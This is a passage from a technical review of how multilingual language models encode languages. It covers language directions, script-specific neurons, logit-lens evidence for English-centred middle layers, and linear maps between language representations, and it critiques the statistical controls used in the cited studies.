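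They studied four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they took words that are single tokens in both languages, subtracted each word's output vector from that of its translation, and averaged the differences. To test whether the resulting direction applies to new words, they left out one word pair at a time and projected its difference onto the direction computed from the others. The projections were mostly positive for translations and centred near zero for random word pairs. The pattern was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

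French and Spanish Wikipedia passages also separated clearly along directions involving either language, but largely overlapped along the male–female direction. Together, these tests are fairly good evidence of stable language directions.

The evidence for orthogonality is much weaker, because whitening makes almost everything orthogonal. Suppose a vocabulary has k tokens in d dimensions, and the whitened vectors have roughly equal lengths. The average squared cosine between two different tokens is then about

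1/d − 1/k

With 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens, the typical cosine is 0.015 whatever the words mean, practically the same as for random vectors. Critics of the method confirmed the problem on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Made-up categories of random words were also nearly orthogonal, and so were category directions computed from an output matrix of random numbers.

The same objection applies to another finding. Marinov and colleagues report that the languages in each family form a simplex, which is a triangle for three languages and a tetrahedron for four. The Germanic tetrahedron was roughly orthogonal to the direction for the Germanic family as a whole. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which the model encodes the family separately from the individual language.

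But any four unit vectors a, b, c and d at right angles to one another have these properties. They are all √2 apart, so they form a regular tetrahedron. Their sum is orthogonal to every difference between them:

(a + b + c + d)·(a − b) = 1 − 1 = 0

The differences a − b and c − d are also orthogonal, and a − b and a − c have a cosine of 0.5. Four lists of random words would therefore produce nearly the same angles.

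A better control estimates the averages for a category and its subcategory from separate words, because the words they share can create orthogonality by themselves. When the researchers who developed the method used this control, the orthogonality disappeared in shuffled vocabularies but remained for real categories. Applying it to languages would make the case for a hierarchy much stronger.

The exceptions to orthogonality follow known relationships between languages and are more convincing. There are 210 pairs of contrasts that share no language. If the contrasts were random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine among these pairs would be about 0.05, so anything well above that needs an explanation. Marinov and colleagues also found that related languages lay closer together within each simplex. Some overlaps came from spelling, however. Contrasts involving German overlapped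 with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises its nouns.

### Script or language?

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested how much of a model's language information depends on the writing system. They examined individual neurons in each layer's feed-forward part, and the features of sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured how often each neuron or feature was active in each language, and selected those whose activity was concentrated in a particular language.

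They repeated the selection after automatically converting sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters. The overlap between the two selections (shared units divided by units in at least one set) was typically below 0.3, though they should largely agree if the units responded to the language itself. The romanised text shared almost no units with English, so the new script didn't make the model treat Hindi as English.

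Scrambling the word order had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap was often above 0.7. The units therefore seem to depend more on the written tokens than on grammar.

Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B translated romanised text reasonably well, but their overlaps were still low, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the difference between scripts.

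Even so, the researchers call the sets "near-disjoint", which is too strong for the higher values. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.3 share 46% of their members, while randomly selected sets would share almost none. The units that responded to both scripts also carried the most information about a language's family, syntax and sound system.

These results concern neurons rather than directions. Two hidden states can be close together even if different neurons produced them, so native and romanised Hindi may be nearer to each other in the residual stream than their neuron overlap suggests.

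Script alone can't explain language directions, because four of Kim and Lee's five languages use the Latin alphabet and the probes could still distinguish them. A language direction more likely combines script, vocabulary and family resemblance in proportions that change with depth, as the clusters in XLM-R did.

### Is the offset the same for every word?

A probe can be highly accurate even if the offset between translations varies a lot from word to word. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show how a probe's accuracy is related to the consistency of the offset. They define the "abstraction" of a concept as the cosine between its difference vectors in two contexts. For English and Spanish, this could be the cosine between *hombre* − *man* and *mujer* − *woman*. A cosine of 1 means that the two differences point in the same direction, though their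 lengths may differ.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on one context, tests it on another, and adjusts the threshold for the new context. The error is then approximately

error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

Here α is the abstraction score, ‖u‖ is the distance between the two languages in the new context, σ is the spread of the hidden states along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If ‖u‖ is six times σ, the error is 0.1% for α = 1 and 6.7% for α = 0.5. So a probe can be 93% accurate on new words even when the offsets are 60 degrees apart.

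Mathewson's variances for NLLB-200 roughly show how constant the offset is in practice, since a shift can remove the language part of the variance but not the interaction. The last two rows of the table follow from his percentages.

| | Isolated words | Words in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept part | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language part | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Interaction | 29.6% | 31.8% |
| Share of the squared distance between translations that a shift removes | 46% | 11% |
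| Typical distance to the translation after the shift, relative to the distance to a different word | 0.63 | 0.57 |

For isolated words, the best shift removes slightly less than half of the squared distance between a word and its translation. The translation is then usually closer than other words, but not always the nearest neighbour.

The language part is so small in the second column partly because words from all 135 languages appeared in the same English sentence, and attention mixed that English context into their vectors. A French word in a French sentence would probably have a larger language part.

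To measure the benefit of removing the language part, Mathewson divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. For isolated words, this ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 he got after shuffling the concept labels. Subtracting each language's mean raised it to 2.46. When he counted only languages with different scripts, it rose from 1.15 to 2.60. A difference in script therefore doesn't prevent NLLB-200 from arranging meanings in a similar way, even if script has a large effect on individual neurons in other models.

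The table also shows why an abstraction score depends on how many word pairs go into each difference vector. With the variances for isolated words, the expected score is about 0.46 when each difference vector comes from a single word pair, and 0.97 when each is an average over 40 pairs, because averaging cancels most of the interaction. A high score for averages therefore does not guarantee that a shift will work for individual words.

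Yang and colleagues tested their theory's prediction that the nonlinear function inside a layer makes difference vectors less parallel. They measured abstraction in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, for 18 bilingual contrasts such as English–Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. When they replaced the nonlinear function with a linear one in the feed-forward block just before the final hidden states, the abstraction score rose for all 18 contrasts. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. This suggests that some of the variation in the offset comes from the model's nonlinear steps, though removing one of them made little practical difference.

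Other variation comes from the words. Using the English sentence, Mathewson measured how similar each concept's vectors were across languages, after removing the three directions of greatest overall variance. The average cosine was 0.77 for words for people and 0.45 for pronouns and words like "this". Languages divide pronouns differently, for example by gender, politeness, or whether "we" includes the listener. The language part is tiny in this setting, so most of the gap must come from the interaction.

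The interaction is partly systematic. Mathewson compared the interaction parts of 15 pairs of related concepts within each language and found an average cosine of 0.17, against roughly zero for unrelated pairs. When one word deviates from the position a shift predicts, related words tend to deviate in a similar direction. A shift can't capture this pattern, but a rotation or another linear map could capture some of it, because it can treat different regions of meaning differently.

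## Reading the middle layers as words: is the shared space English?

The logit lens compares hidden states with words, whereas probes and similarity scores compare them with one another. It applies the output step that normally follows the last layer to a middle layer instead. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. The claim that multilingual models "think in English" whatever language they read or write comes mainly from this method.

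### How the logit lens works

Each token t in the vocabulary has an output vector u(t). To predict the next token, the model rescales its final hidden state to a standard length, takes the inner product of the result h with every output vector, and converts these scores into probabilities:

P(t) = e^(u(t)·h) / sum of e^(u(s)·h) over all tokens s

Hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can apply the same formula to one from layer 20. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

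This assumes that layer 20 uses the same coordinates as the output. Training doesn't guarantee this, because only the final hidden state has to fit the output vectors. If a middle layer stored "flower" along a different direction and later layers rotated it towards that word's output vector, the lens would miss the word or show an unrelated one. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that the lens can be poorly calibrated for this reason, especially in early layers. It uses the lens only on the last ten layers.

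The tuned lens is designed to correct the mismatch. For each layer, it first applies an affine map fitted to predict the final hidden state. But this creates a different problem for multilingual research. If the model is about to write Chinese, the map is fitted to turn the middle layer's contents into Chinese, even if they were English.

### English words inside Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the original lens on Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained on text that was about 90% English. A typical prompt, which contained no English, listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the Chinese blank. They chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could read off the probabilities of both words in a pair, such as 花 and "flower", at every layer.

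In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the translation task went through three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40, the lens gave a nearly uniform distribution over the 32,000 tokens.
- In layers 41 to 70, the probability was concentrated on a few tokens, and the English word dominated.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The pattern was the same in the smaller models and in a task where the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English. In German, French and Russian, English rose first even for repetition. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the difference, since only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens. A word split into several tokens has no single output vector that a hidden state could be close to.

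They propose that Llama 2's middle layers represent abstract concepts, which lie closer to English output vectors than to those of other languages, rather than that the model translates into English and back. They also measured "token energy", which compares a hidden state's alignment with the output vectors to the output vectors' alignment with one another. It stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of a middle-layer hidden state has little effect on the lens's word scores.

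The difference in closeness can be very small. For two words, the formula for the lens reduces to

log(P(flower) / P(花)) = (u(flower) − u(花))·h

so the result depends on a single direction. In the largest model, h has a length of about 90 and the output vectors have an average length of 1.52. If the two output vectors are at right angles, a cosine of about 0.015 between h and their difference is enough to make "flower" 20 times as likely as 花. About one random direction in six would have a cosine at least that large in size. The evidence for an English bias is that English wins across many words, not that it wins by a wide margin in probability.

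### The language depends on the training data

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, repeated the experiment with three 13-billion-parameter models and 166 words and phrases. When the answers were in Japanese, Llama 2 again had English words in its middle layers. Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training on mostly Japanese text, had both English and Japanese words there. LLM-jp, trained on equal amounts of the two languages, had mostly Japanese words, with almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.

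LLM-jp's middle layers favoured English when the answer was in French, but Japanese when it was in Chinese. Zhong and colleagues infer that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target language. However, some of the Japanese score could come from the Chinese answer, because the two languages share characters. The researchers chose words that are spelled differently in the two languages, but in their example, Japanese 原則 and Chinese 原则 ("principle") start with the same character.

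One of their examples suggests that the bias affects facts as well as wording, though a single question isn't much evidence. They asked, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama 2's middle layers gave "nine", for September, when American schools start. The correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. "Nine" appeared once in Swallow and not at all in LLM-jp.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) finds a similar difference in newer models answering English science questions. Qwen-3 moved to English tokens at earlier layers than Swallow or CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese.

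Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model maps inputs of all kinds into one shared space, computes there, and converts the result into the required output. If one language dominates the training data, the shared space lies close to that language's output words.

Their tests used ordinary text. When Llama 3 processed Chinese Wikipedia, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, Chinese tokens dominated the middle layers even when the input was English.

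BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, and no language dominated its middle layers. The tokens nearest to its hidden states there were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. But English and Chinese sentences had more similar hidden states when they were translations of each other than when they were mismatched. So languages can share a space even when the lens doesn't decode it as any one language.

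### Which words pass through English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They had each of four models generate 720 sentences and, for each word of the output, used the lens to list the words found across the layers. GPT-4o then judged whether each list contained an English translation or close synonym of the output word.

When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, its middle layers read as "water", "lake" and "sun" before it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but not as English words before it wrote "du" and "le". In general, nouns and verbs often passed through English this way, while prepositions and determiners rarely did in Llama and Aya-23-35B. This makes sense if the middle layers hold concepts, because choosing "le" requires the gender of the French noun, which English "the" doesn't provide.

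For Mandarin, 71% of words passed through English in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which covers the most languages of the four.

These percentages are probably too high. Each word had a long list of candidates, and one match was enough. Schut and colleagues report no baseline with lists from other sentences, and their instructions to GPT-4o give "how" as a close synonym of Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). The contrast between nouns and function words is more convincing, since chance matches should be more common for a word like "the" than for "lake".

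### Steering in English

Schut and colleagues also tested whether English matters to the output. For each of 72 words, such as "animal", they computed a topic vector from the difference between the hidden states of sentences with and without the word. They added this vector and one for the output language while the model completed a prompt. They counted steering as successful if the word appeared and the text remained coherent. English topic vectors generally worked best, even for output in Dutch, French, German or Mandarin. They argue that in a universal space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

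But a neutral space could produce the same result if English vectors give a better estimate of the topic. The vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to its language, and the unrelated parts are all the same size, then the shared part makes up about 80% of the squared length. A vector with a smaller unrelated part would steer better in every language. The English vectors may well have a smaller unrelated part, because the models had more English training data and the English words averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 tokens, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 for French, German and Dutch, and 3.5 for Mandarin in Mixtral.

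Another of their experiments fits a neutral space better. They asked a question about a capital city in two languages and mixed the hidden states in varying proportions. The models gave the right city about as often as they did in each language separately, although they leaned towards answering in English.

Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3 with a vector for the difference between "Good" and "Bad" and report that English words worked about as well as words in the language of the text. Their figures are too noisy to compare the two, because the standard deviation between runs was 0.02 to 0.04. In Spanish text, the positive vector raised the average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.159 with English words and to 0.175 with Spanish ones. In Chinese text, the score rose from 0.178 to 0.179 with English words and fell to 0.153 with Chinese ones.

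### Different probes give different languages

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* tests whether the English bias depends on the measuring method. The researchers used up to 12 models and 27 languages, with tasks that included copying, gap-filling, translation and open-ended text. For the open-ended part, they used 882 exam-style questions in ten languages, none of them English, and identified the language of the hidden states in three ways:

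- They generated short continuations from middle layers with the original logit lens and ran a language-identification program on them.
- They did the same with the tuned lens.
- They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states of each language at each layer, using up to 100 texts per language, and calculated which distribution a new hidden state most likely came from.

The original lens gave far more weight to English than the other two, which mostly favoured the language of the question. The gap between the original lens and the Gaussian method was largest in the third quarter of the layers, especially in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus-8B, the most multilingual base model, both methods gave English little weight. The researchers also compared the two methods at stages of OLMo-2's and Apertus's training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion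 tokens, and they rarely agreed at any stage.

This seriously weakens the argument that English words in the lens's output mean the model works in English. It doesn't show that the lens is wrong, because the alternatives have their own biases. The tuned lens can hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues rejected it. The Gaussian method learns what hidden states look like for each input language, so, like the centroid test, it may mainly detect the input language.

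The original observation also held up. On translation prompts without English, Llama 2 still gave English words a relatively high probability, while Aya-23-8B and Apertus did so less. The open-ended figures for English may be too high, because some of the lens's continuations were hard to interpret and the scoring, which allowed only a fixed list of languages, may have counted some garbled text as English. The researchers say they can't tell which method is right, and they ran no causal tests.

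### Telling the explanations apart

There are three possible explanations for the English words:

- The space is English: the model first produces the English word, and later layers need it to find the Chinese one.
- The space is neutral, but its concepts lie closest to English output words.
- The lens creates the appearance, because the middle layers use different coordinates from the output.

A mismatch of coordinates might favour English tokens in general, but it can't easily explain why "flower" appears for "fleur". Wu and colleagues also found that output vectors have a predictable effect in the middle of Llama 2. At layer 17, they added the difference between the output vectors for "start" and "end" while the model was writing a call to Python's `range` function. This changed up to 67% of one-argument calls into the two-argument form, so the coordinates must match to some extent. A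 partial mismatch could still exaggerate English's lead over Chinese. The reversal in Baichuan-2 doesn't rule this out, because the output vectors depend on the training data too.

A neutral space near English words fits the evidence best, mainly because of BLOOM, but most of that evidence is correlational. Interventions would separate the explanations better:

| Experiment | If the space is English | If it is neutral but near English | If the lens creates the appearance |
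|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the part of h along u(flower) − u(花), then let the model continue | The Chinese answer gets worse | Little effect | Little effect |
| Replace the hidden state with the concept's average over several languages other than English | Works worse than a state from an English prompt | Works about as well | No clear prediction |

The first experiment needs a control that removes a component of the same size along a random direction. The second resembles the experiment in which Dumas and colleagues patched in concept averages.

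*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) comes closest to checking the lens against an intervention, by applying both the lens and activation patching to the same translation prompts. For translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the lens gave English function words a total probability of 0.012 at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22 and 0.03 at layer 33. For Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. Patching pointed to mostly the same layers for these changes, which suggests that the model has a real default towards English and the Latin alphabet before it settles on the target language. But the source text was English, so the English words may have come from the prompt. Repeating the comparison with French-to-Russian prompts would rule that out.

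## Fitting a map from one language to another and testing it on unseen pairs

The logit lens can't show whether a single operation converts every English hidden state into its French counterpart. To find out, researchers fit a map on some translation pairs and test it on the rest.

### Word embeddings

Most of the methods come from work on word embeddings, older tables that store one vector per word. In 2013, *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* used an unrestricted matrix, which could stretch and skew the space. In 2015, Xing and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1 and required the matrix to be orthogonal, meaning that it can only rotate and reflect the space. This preserves the angles that a search by cosine relies on. According to Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) in *Fair Fact-Checking*, Smith and colleagues confirmed the benefit of this constraint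 in 2017, and Conneau and colleagues removed the need for a dictionary in 2018.

The method without a dictionary trains a small network to distinguish rotated English vectors from real French ones, and adjusts the rotation until the network can't. English and French words that are then each other's nearest neighbours serve as a provisional dictionary for fitting a better rotation. This relies on the two languages being nearly isomorphic, meaning that their word vectors form nearly the same arrangement. Later studies found that distant languages often lack this similarity, and that the method could then fail altogether.

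A multilingual model learns all its languages together, so its English and French vectors may already be close. A fitted map therefore has to match unseen pairs better than the unmapped vectors do.

### Five kinds of map

The rows of a matrix X are n English vectors, the corresponding rows of Y are the vectors of their French translations, and x̄ and ȳ are the mean rows. The table lists the usual maps in order of flexibility, with the number of adjustable parameters each has when hidden states have 2,048 dimensions.

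| Map | Prediction for an English vector x | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | x | 0 |
| Shift | x + b | 2,048 |
| Procrustes, with a shift | (x − x̄)W + ȳ, where WᵀW = I | 2.1 million |
| Affine | xW + b | 4.2 million |
| Small neural network | ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ | 8.4 million |

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every fit minimises the total squared distance between the predicted and actual French vectors. Each of the first four maps is a special case of the next, so the error on the training pairs cannot rise as we go down the list.

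The best shift is the difference of means, b = ȳ − x̄.

For the Procrustes map, subtract the means and compute the cross-covariance M = XᵀY. A singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains only stretching factors. The best rotation or reflection leaves out the stretching:

W = UVᵀ

A rotation doesn't change the length of any vector. Minimising the squared distance is therefore equivalent to maximising the total inner product between the rotated English vectors and their French counterparts, and UVᵀ achieves the maximum.

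The affine map also has a closed form, with X and Y centred in the formula for W:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY and b = ȳ − x̄W

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With a positive λ, which penalises large weights, it is ridge regression. Zhou and colleagues chose λ between 0.01 and 10,000 by testing each value on pairs set aside for the purpose. The neural network's weights have no closed-form solution, so they trained it step by step and stopped when it no longer improved on other pairs.

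*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) builds the same family by adding constraints to an affine map. It also tries a shortcut that fits an unconstrained matrix and then makes it orthogonal, whereas Procrustes finds the best orthogonal matrix directly.

### Finding the quarter turn

In the dog, cat and house example, a shift got all three translations wrong. Procrustes recovers the quarter turn that fixes them. Centring leaves the third coordinate at 0 for every word, so only two coordinates matter:

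| Word | English, centred | French, centred |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| house | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Each entry of M multiplies one English coordinate by one French coordinate and adds up the three words. The top left entry is 1×0 + 0×(−1) + (−1)×1 = −1. The whole matrix splits into a stretch and an orthogonal factor:

[[-1, 2], [-2, 1]] = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] × [[0, 1], [-1, 0]]

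The orthogonal factor sends (x, y) to (−y, x), which is the quarter turn. Least squares gives the same matrix here because the two arrangements match exactly. Real hidden states never match exactly, so the two methods give different maps.

The three words don't determine what W should do to the third coordinate, because keeping it and flipping it fit equally well. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and a short list of word pairs leaves W's effect on most of them undetermined.

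### Why too few pairs give a perfect fit

Suppose three English words have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying the first by a matrix W gives the first row of W, and likewise for the second and third. A researcher can therefore translate all three words perfectly by writing their French vectors into the first three rows. W is then just a lookup table, and this method would fit the pairs equally well if someone shuffled the French words.

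The same trick works for any English vectors that are linearly independent, which is typical when there are no more pairs than dimensions. The matrix

W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

gives XW = Y exactly, whatever Y contains.

Such a map can distort the vectors of new words. Least squares divides by the spread s of the English training vectors along each direction. If s is 0.01, it multiplies any new deviation in that direction by 100, including noise. Ridge regression multiplies by s/(s² + λ) instead, which is about 1 when s and λ are both 0.01. Ahmad and colleagues fitted an unconstrained matrix on 750 pairs in 3,072 or more dimensions, and their models then judged facts less accurately than with no map.

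An orthogonal matrix can't amplify anything or fit arbitrary pairs exactly, but it can still overfit. Suppose two sets of random vectors are unrelated, with as many pairs as dimensions and equal variance in every direction. The best rotation raises the average cosine between the arbitrary partners to about 0.75. Two unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so nearest-neighbour search would find every "translation" in the training set. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces this overfitting, but a rotation's training accuracy can still be misleading.

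### A sound test

The test pairs should contain new concepts, not just new sentences. If "the dog is asleep" is in the training set and "the dog is hungry" is in the test set, a map can succeed just by learning where "dog" goes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a study of maps between different models, uses a stricter test with words that share no stem with the training words, so training on "teach" can't help with "teacher".

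That study tested whether each mapped vector could be used to identify its word among 2,500 candidates. In the middle layers, this worked 95.5% of the time with rotations and 91.7% with ridge regression. The receiving model's own vectors, which provide a meaningful ceiling, scored 98.2%.

P@1 is hard to interpret without the size of the candidate pool, because a larger pool tends to contain more wrong candidates that are close to the right one. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged their pool from about 1,000 sentences to about 5,000, the accuracy of the same Procrustes maps fell from 88.7% to 77.5%.

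A fitted map needs at least three comparisons:

- The identity, because the vectors may already match.
- A shift alone, because much of the gain from a bigger map may come from moving the mean.
- The same kind of map, fitted on shuffled pairs and tested on correct ones.

Comparing a map with one fitted on shuffled pairs does not replace comparing it with a shift alone. The best shift depends only on the two languages' means, so it is the same however a researcher pairs the sentences. A Procrustes map fitted on shuffled pairs therefore has the right shift but a useless rotation, and may do worse than the shift alone. Beating this shuffled map shows that the pairing matters, but not that the rotation adds anything to a shift.

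Retrieval should come with a measure of reconstruction error, such as

R² = 1 − ‖Ŷ − Y‖² / ‖Y − ȳ‖²

where Ŷ contains the predictions and ȳ is the mean of the French test vectors. The two can disagree. Least squares moves uncertain predictions towards the mean, which lowers the squared error but makes different words harder to tell apart. A high P@1 with a low R² means that the translation was closer than other candidates, though still far away.

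Finally, results should include the number of pairs alongside the number of dimensions. Refitting with more pairs is an easy way to check whether there were enough. If test accuracy is still rising at the largest training set, a low score may mean that there were too few pairs, not that no map exists.

### Single concepts in ten multilingual models

*Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (Peng and Søgaard, 2024) is the most extensive test on individual concepts. It used 4,397 nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning and links the groups across languages. Peng and Søgaard fitted an orthogonal map into English from each of French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai, using 3,000 of the concepts, and tested it on the other 1,397. They did this for ten models from the Llama 2, mT0, BLOOMZ and Aya101 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

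They got each concept's vector either by giving the model the word alone or by asking it to summarise the concept in one word of the same language and taking the last hidden state.

To find the nearest English concept, they corrected the cosine for hubs, which are vectors that lie close to almost everything:

score(x, y) = 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r is a vector's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language. The correction improved accuracy, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from plain cosine search. Peng and Søgaard don't say what the candidate pool was.

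The table gives P@1 in percent before and after the mapping. The "ceiling" in brackets is the score when the map is also fitted on the test pairs.

| Language | Llama2-13B, word alone | Llama2-13B, prompted | mT0 13B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.8 → 32.0 (98.5) | 59.3 → 53.6 (87.5) | 29.7 → 50.0 (56.6) |
| Romanian | 21.1 → 14.6 (96.1) | 38.9 → 36.7 (82.4) | 9.6 → 41.2 (53.4) |
| Basque | 13.7 → 5.7 (97.0) | 20.3 → 15.8 (75.3) | 1.9 → 5.7 (16.7) |
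| Finnish | 9.5 → 3.9 (93.7) | 23.9 → 18.7 (80.0) | 5.2 → 34.9 (50.5) |
| Japanese | 24.2 → 6.4 (98.1) | 15.6 → 23.5 (88.1) | 6.7 → 33.4 (48.3) |
| Thai | 0.9 → 0.4 (90.2) | 1.4 → 1.9 (46.4) | 6.3 → 29.1 (48.1) |

Peng and Søgaard take the high ceilings as evidence that a linear map exists, and conclude that all the languages can be aligned with English almost equally well. The Thai figures give good reason to doubt this. For words alone in Llama2-13B, the ceiling was 90.2%, but the map fitted without the test pairs got only 5 of the 1,397 concepts right. Llama2-13B has 5,120 dimensions and the ceiling is fitted on 4,397 pairs, so the rotation has enough free parameters to memorise them. Fitting a ceiling on shuffled pairs would show how much of the 90.2% is memorisation.

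The scores on unseen concepts are more informative. With words alone, the fitted map did worse than no map in 40 of the 60 combinations of model and language. The drop is most likely due to overfitting. Leaving the vectors alone is also an orthogonal map (a rotation by zero degrees), so the fitted map must have had at least as low a squared error on the training pairs. The map improved the scores for all six languages in only one model, the smallest mT0, which has 1,024 dimensions and therefore about three training pairs per dimension.

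Identical spellings probably contribute too. About 15% of the concepts are spelled the same in French as in English, and about 10% are in Romanian. When the model is given such a word alone, it produces the same vector for both languages, so the identity map already matches them exactly and a fitted rotation can only make the match worse.

The results from the prompted mT0 model are much better evidence for a simple map. The Finnish score rose from 5.2% to 34.9%, and the French score after mapping was close to its ceiling. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the prompted French score rose from 2.6% to 55.6%. These maps clearly carry over to new concepts. But the prompt names the language, which could add a similar offset to every vector in that language. A rotation can remove much of that offset by turning one language's mean vector towards the other's. Without a shift-only comparison, it's hard to know how much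 of the gain comes from the arrangement of the concepts.

#### Size, language, abstractness and prompting

Peng and Søgaard report that larger models generally align better, but the Llama 2 results don't follow this pattern. For prompted French, accuracy after mapping was 51.4% in the 7B model, 53.6% in the 13B and 49.0% in the 70B. The 70B model has the most dimensions (8,192), but its map was trained on the same number of concepts as the others. Its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 44.3% and then 49.0% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 2,000 and then 3,000 concepts, so more training data would probably have raised it further.

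French and Romanian, the two Indo-European languages, usually did best. Peng and Søgaard attribute this to structural similarity between languages, but the amount of training data also matters. In the prompted mT0 model, Finnish, Japanese and Thai were not far behind Romanian, while Basque was far below all of them. The web corpus that Peng and Søgaard use to gauge how much text is available has 105 million tokens of Basque, compared with 10.8 billion of Thai. Data can't be the whole explanation, since the corpus has more Japanese than Romanian.

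Abstract concepts such as "happiness" tended to score higher than physical ones such as "vehicle". For prompted French in Llama2-13B, the scores were 63.5% and 50.1%. The abstract words had more senses on average, so ambiguity doesn't explain the gap. They were also more frequent, with a median of 12,787 occurrences in English Wikipedia against 5,122. Peng and Søgaard suspect frequency is the cause but didn't control for it. The training set is another possible cause, since it included 78% of the abstract concepts and only 61% of the physical ones. An abstract test concept was therefore more likely to have a closely related concept in the training set.

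Prompting lowered the ceilings, which Peng and Søgaard interpret as prompting partly breaking the alignment. On unseen concepts, however, prompting improved results for Llama2-13B and worsened them for Aya101 in all six languages. The lower ceilings could instead mean that prompted vectors vary along fewer directions, which leaves less room for memorisation.

#### Newer results

These models date from 2022 to 2024. More recent work mostly maps whole sentences or separately trained models, so it doesn't update the figures for single concepts.

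*Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) tests how well translations of TED talk sentences can be found across ten languages, each with its own pretrained model. It maps all the languages into one common space instead of fitting a separate map for each of the 45 language pairs. Without a map, accuracy was near zero. Correcting the geometry after orthogonal alignment did better than orthogonal maps alone, for both the average and the worst language pair. This is some evidence that sentence spaces differ by more than a rotation, at least between separate models.

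### Whitening before the rotation

A better inner product might make the languages easier to align. Marinov and colleagues measured angles between languages with the causal inner product, which whitens vectors using the covariance of the model's output vectors. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal tested whether whitening before a Procrustes fit improves the result in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (2026).

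They mapped concept directions, not words. For the direction from male to female, for instance, they averaged the differences between final-layer hidden states over many word pairs. The map whitens the source direction v, rotates it, and reverses the whitening with the target language's covariance:

v̂ = Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(−1/2) v

The score for v̂ was its cosine similarity with the direction computed in the target language. The experiment covered 17 models and four language pairs, or 68 combinations.

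The control replaces each covariance with one that has the same eigenvalues (the amount of variance along each axis) but random eigenvectors (the directions of those axes). If the causal geometry matters, whitening should help more with the real axes than with random ones. Whitening beat plain Procrustes in 50.3% of cases with the real axes and 51.0% with the random ones. The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, respectively, and a paired test found no significant difference (p = 0.95).

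Whitening raised cosine similarity by only 0.001, which is too small a gain to need explaining, though Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit to the dampening of high-variance directions. More importantly, neither version was noticeably better than plain Procrustes.

The experiment doesn't rule out every use of whitening, because it measures cosines between concept directions, and whitening could affect word retrieval differently. Acharya and colleagues also selected each language's tokens by script. A script filter can't separate English from French, so the source and target covariances would be nearly identical for two languages with the same alphabet. The experiment also didn't try the covariance of the hidden states, which determines how the points in a Procrustes fit spread out.

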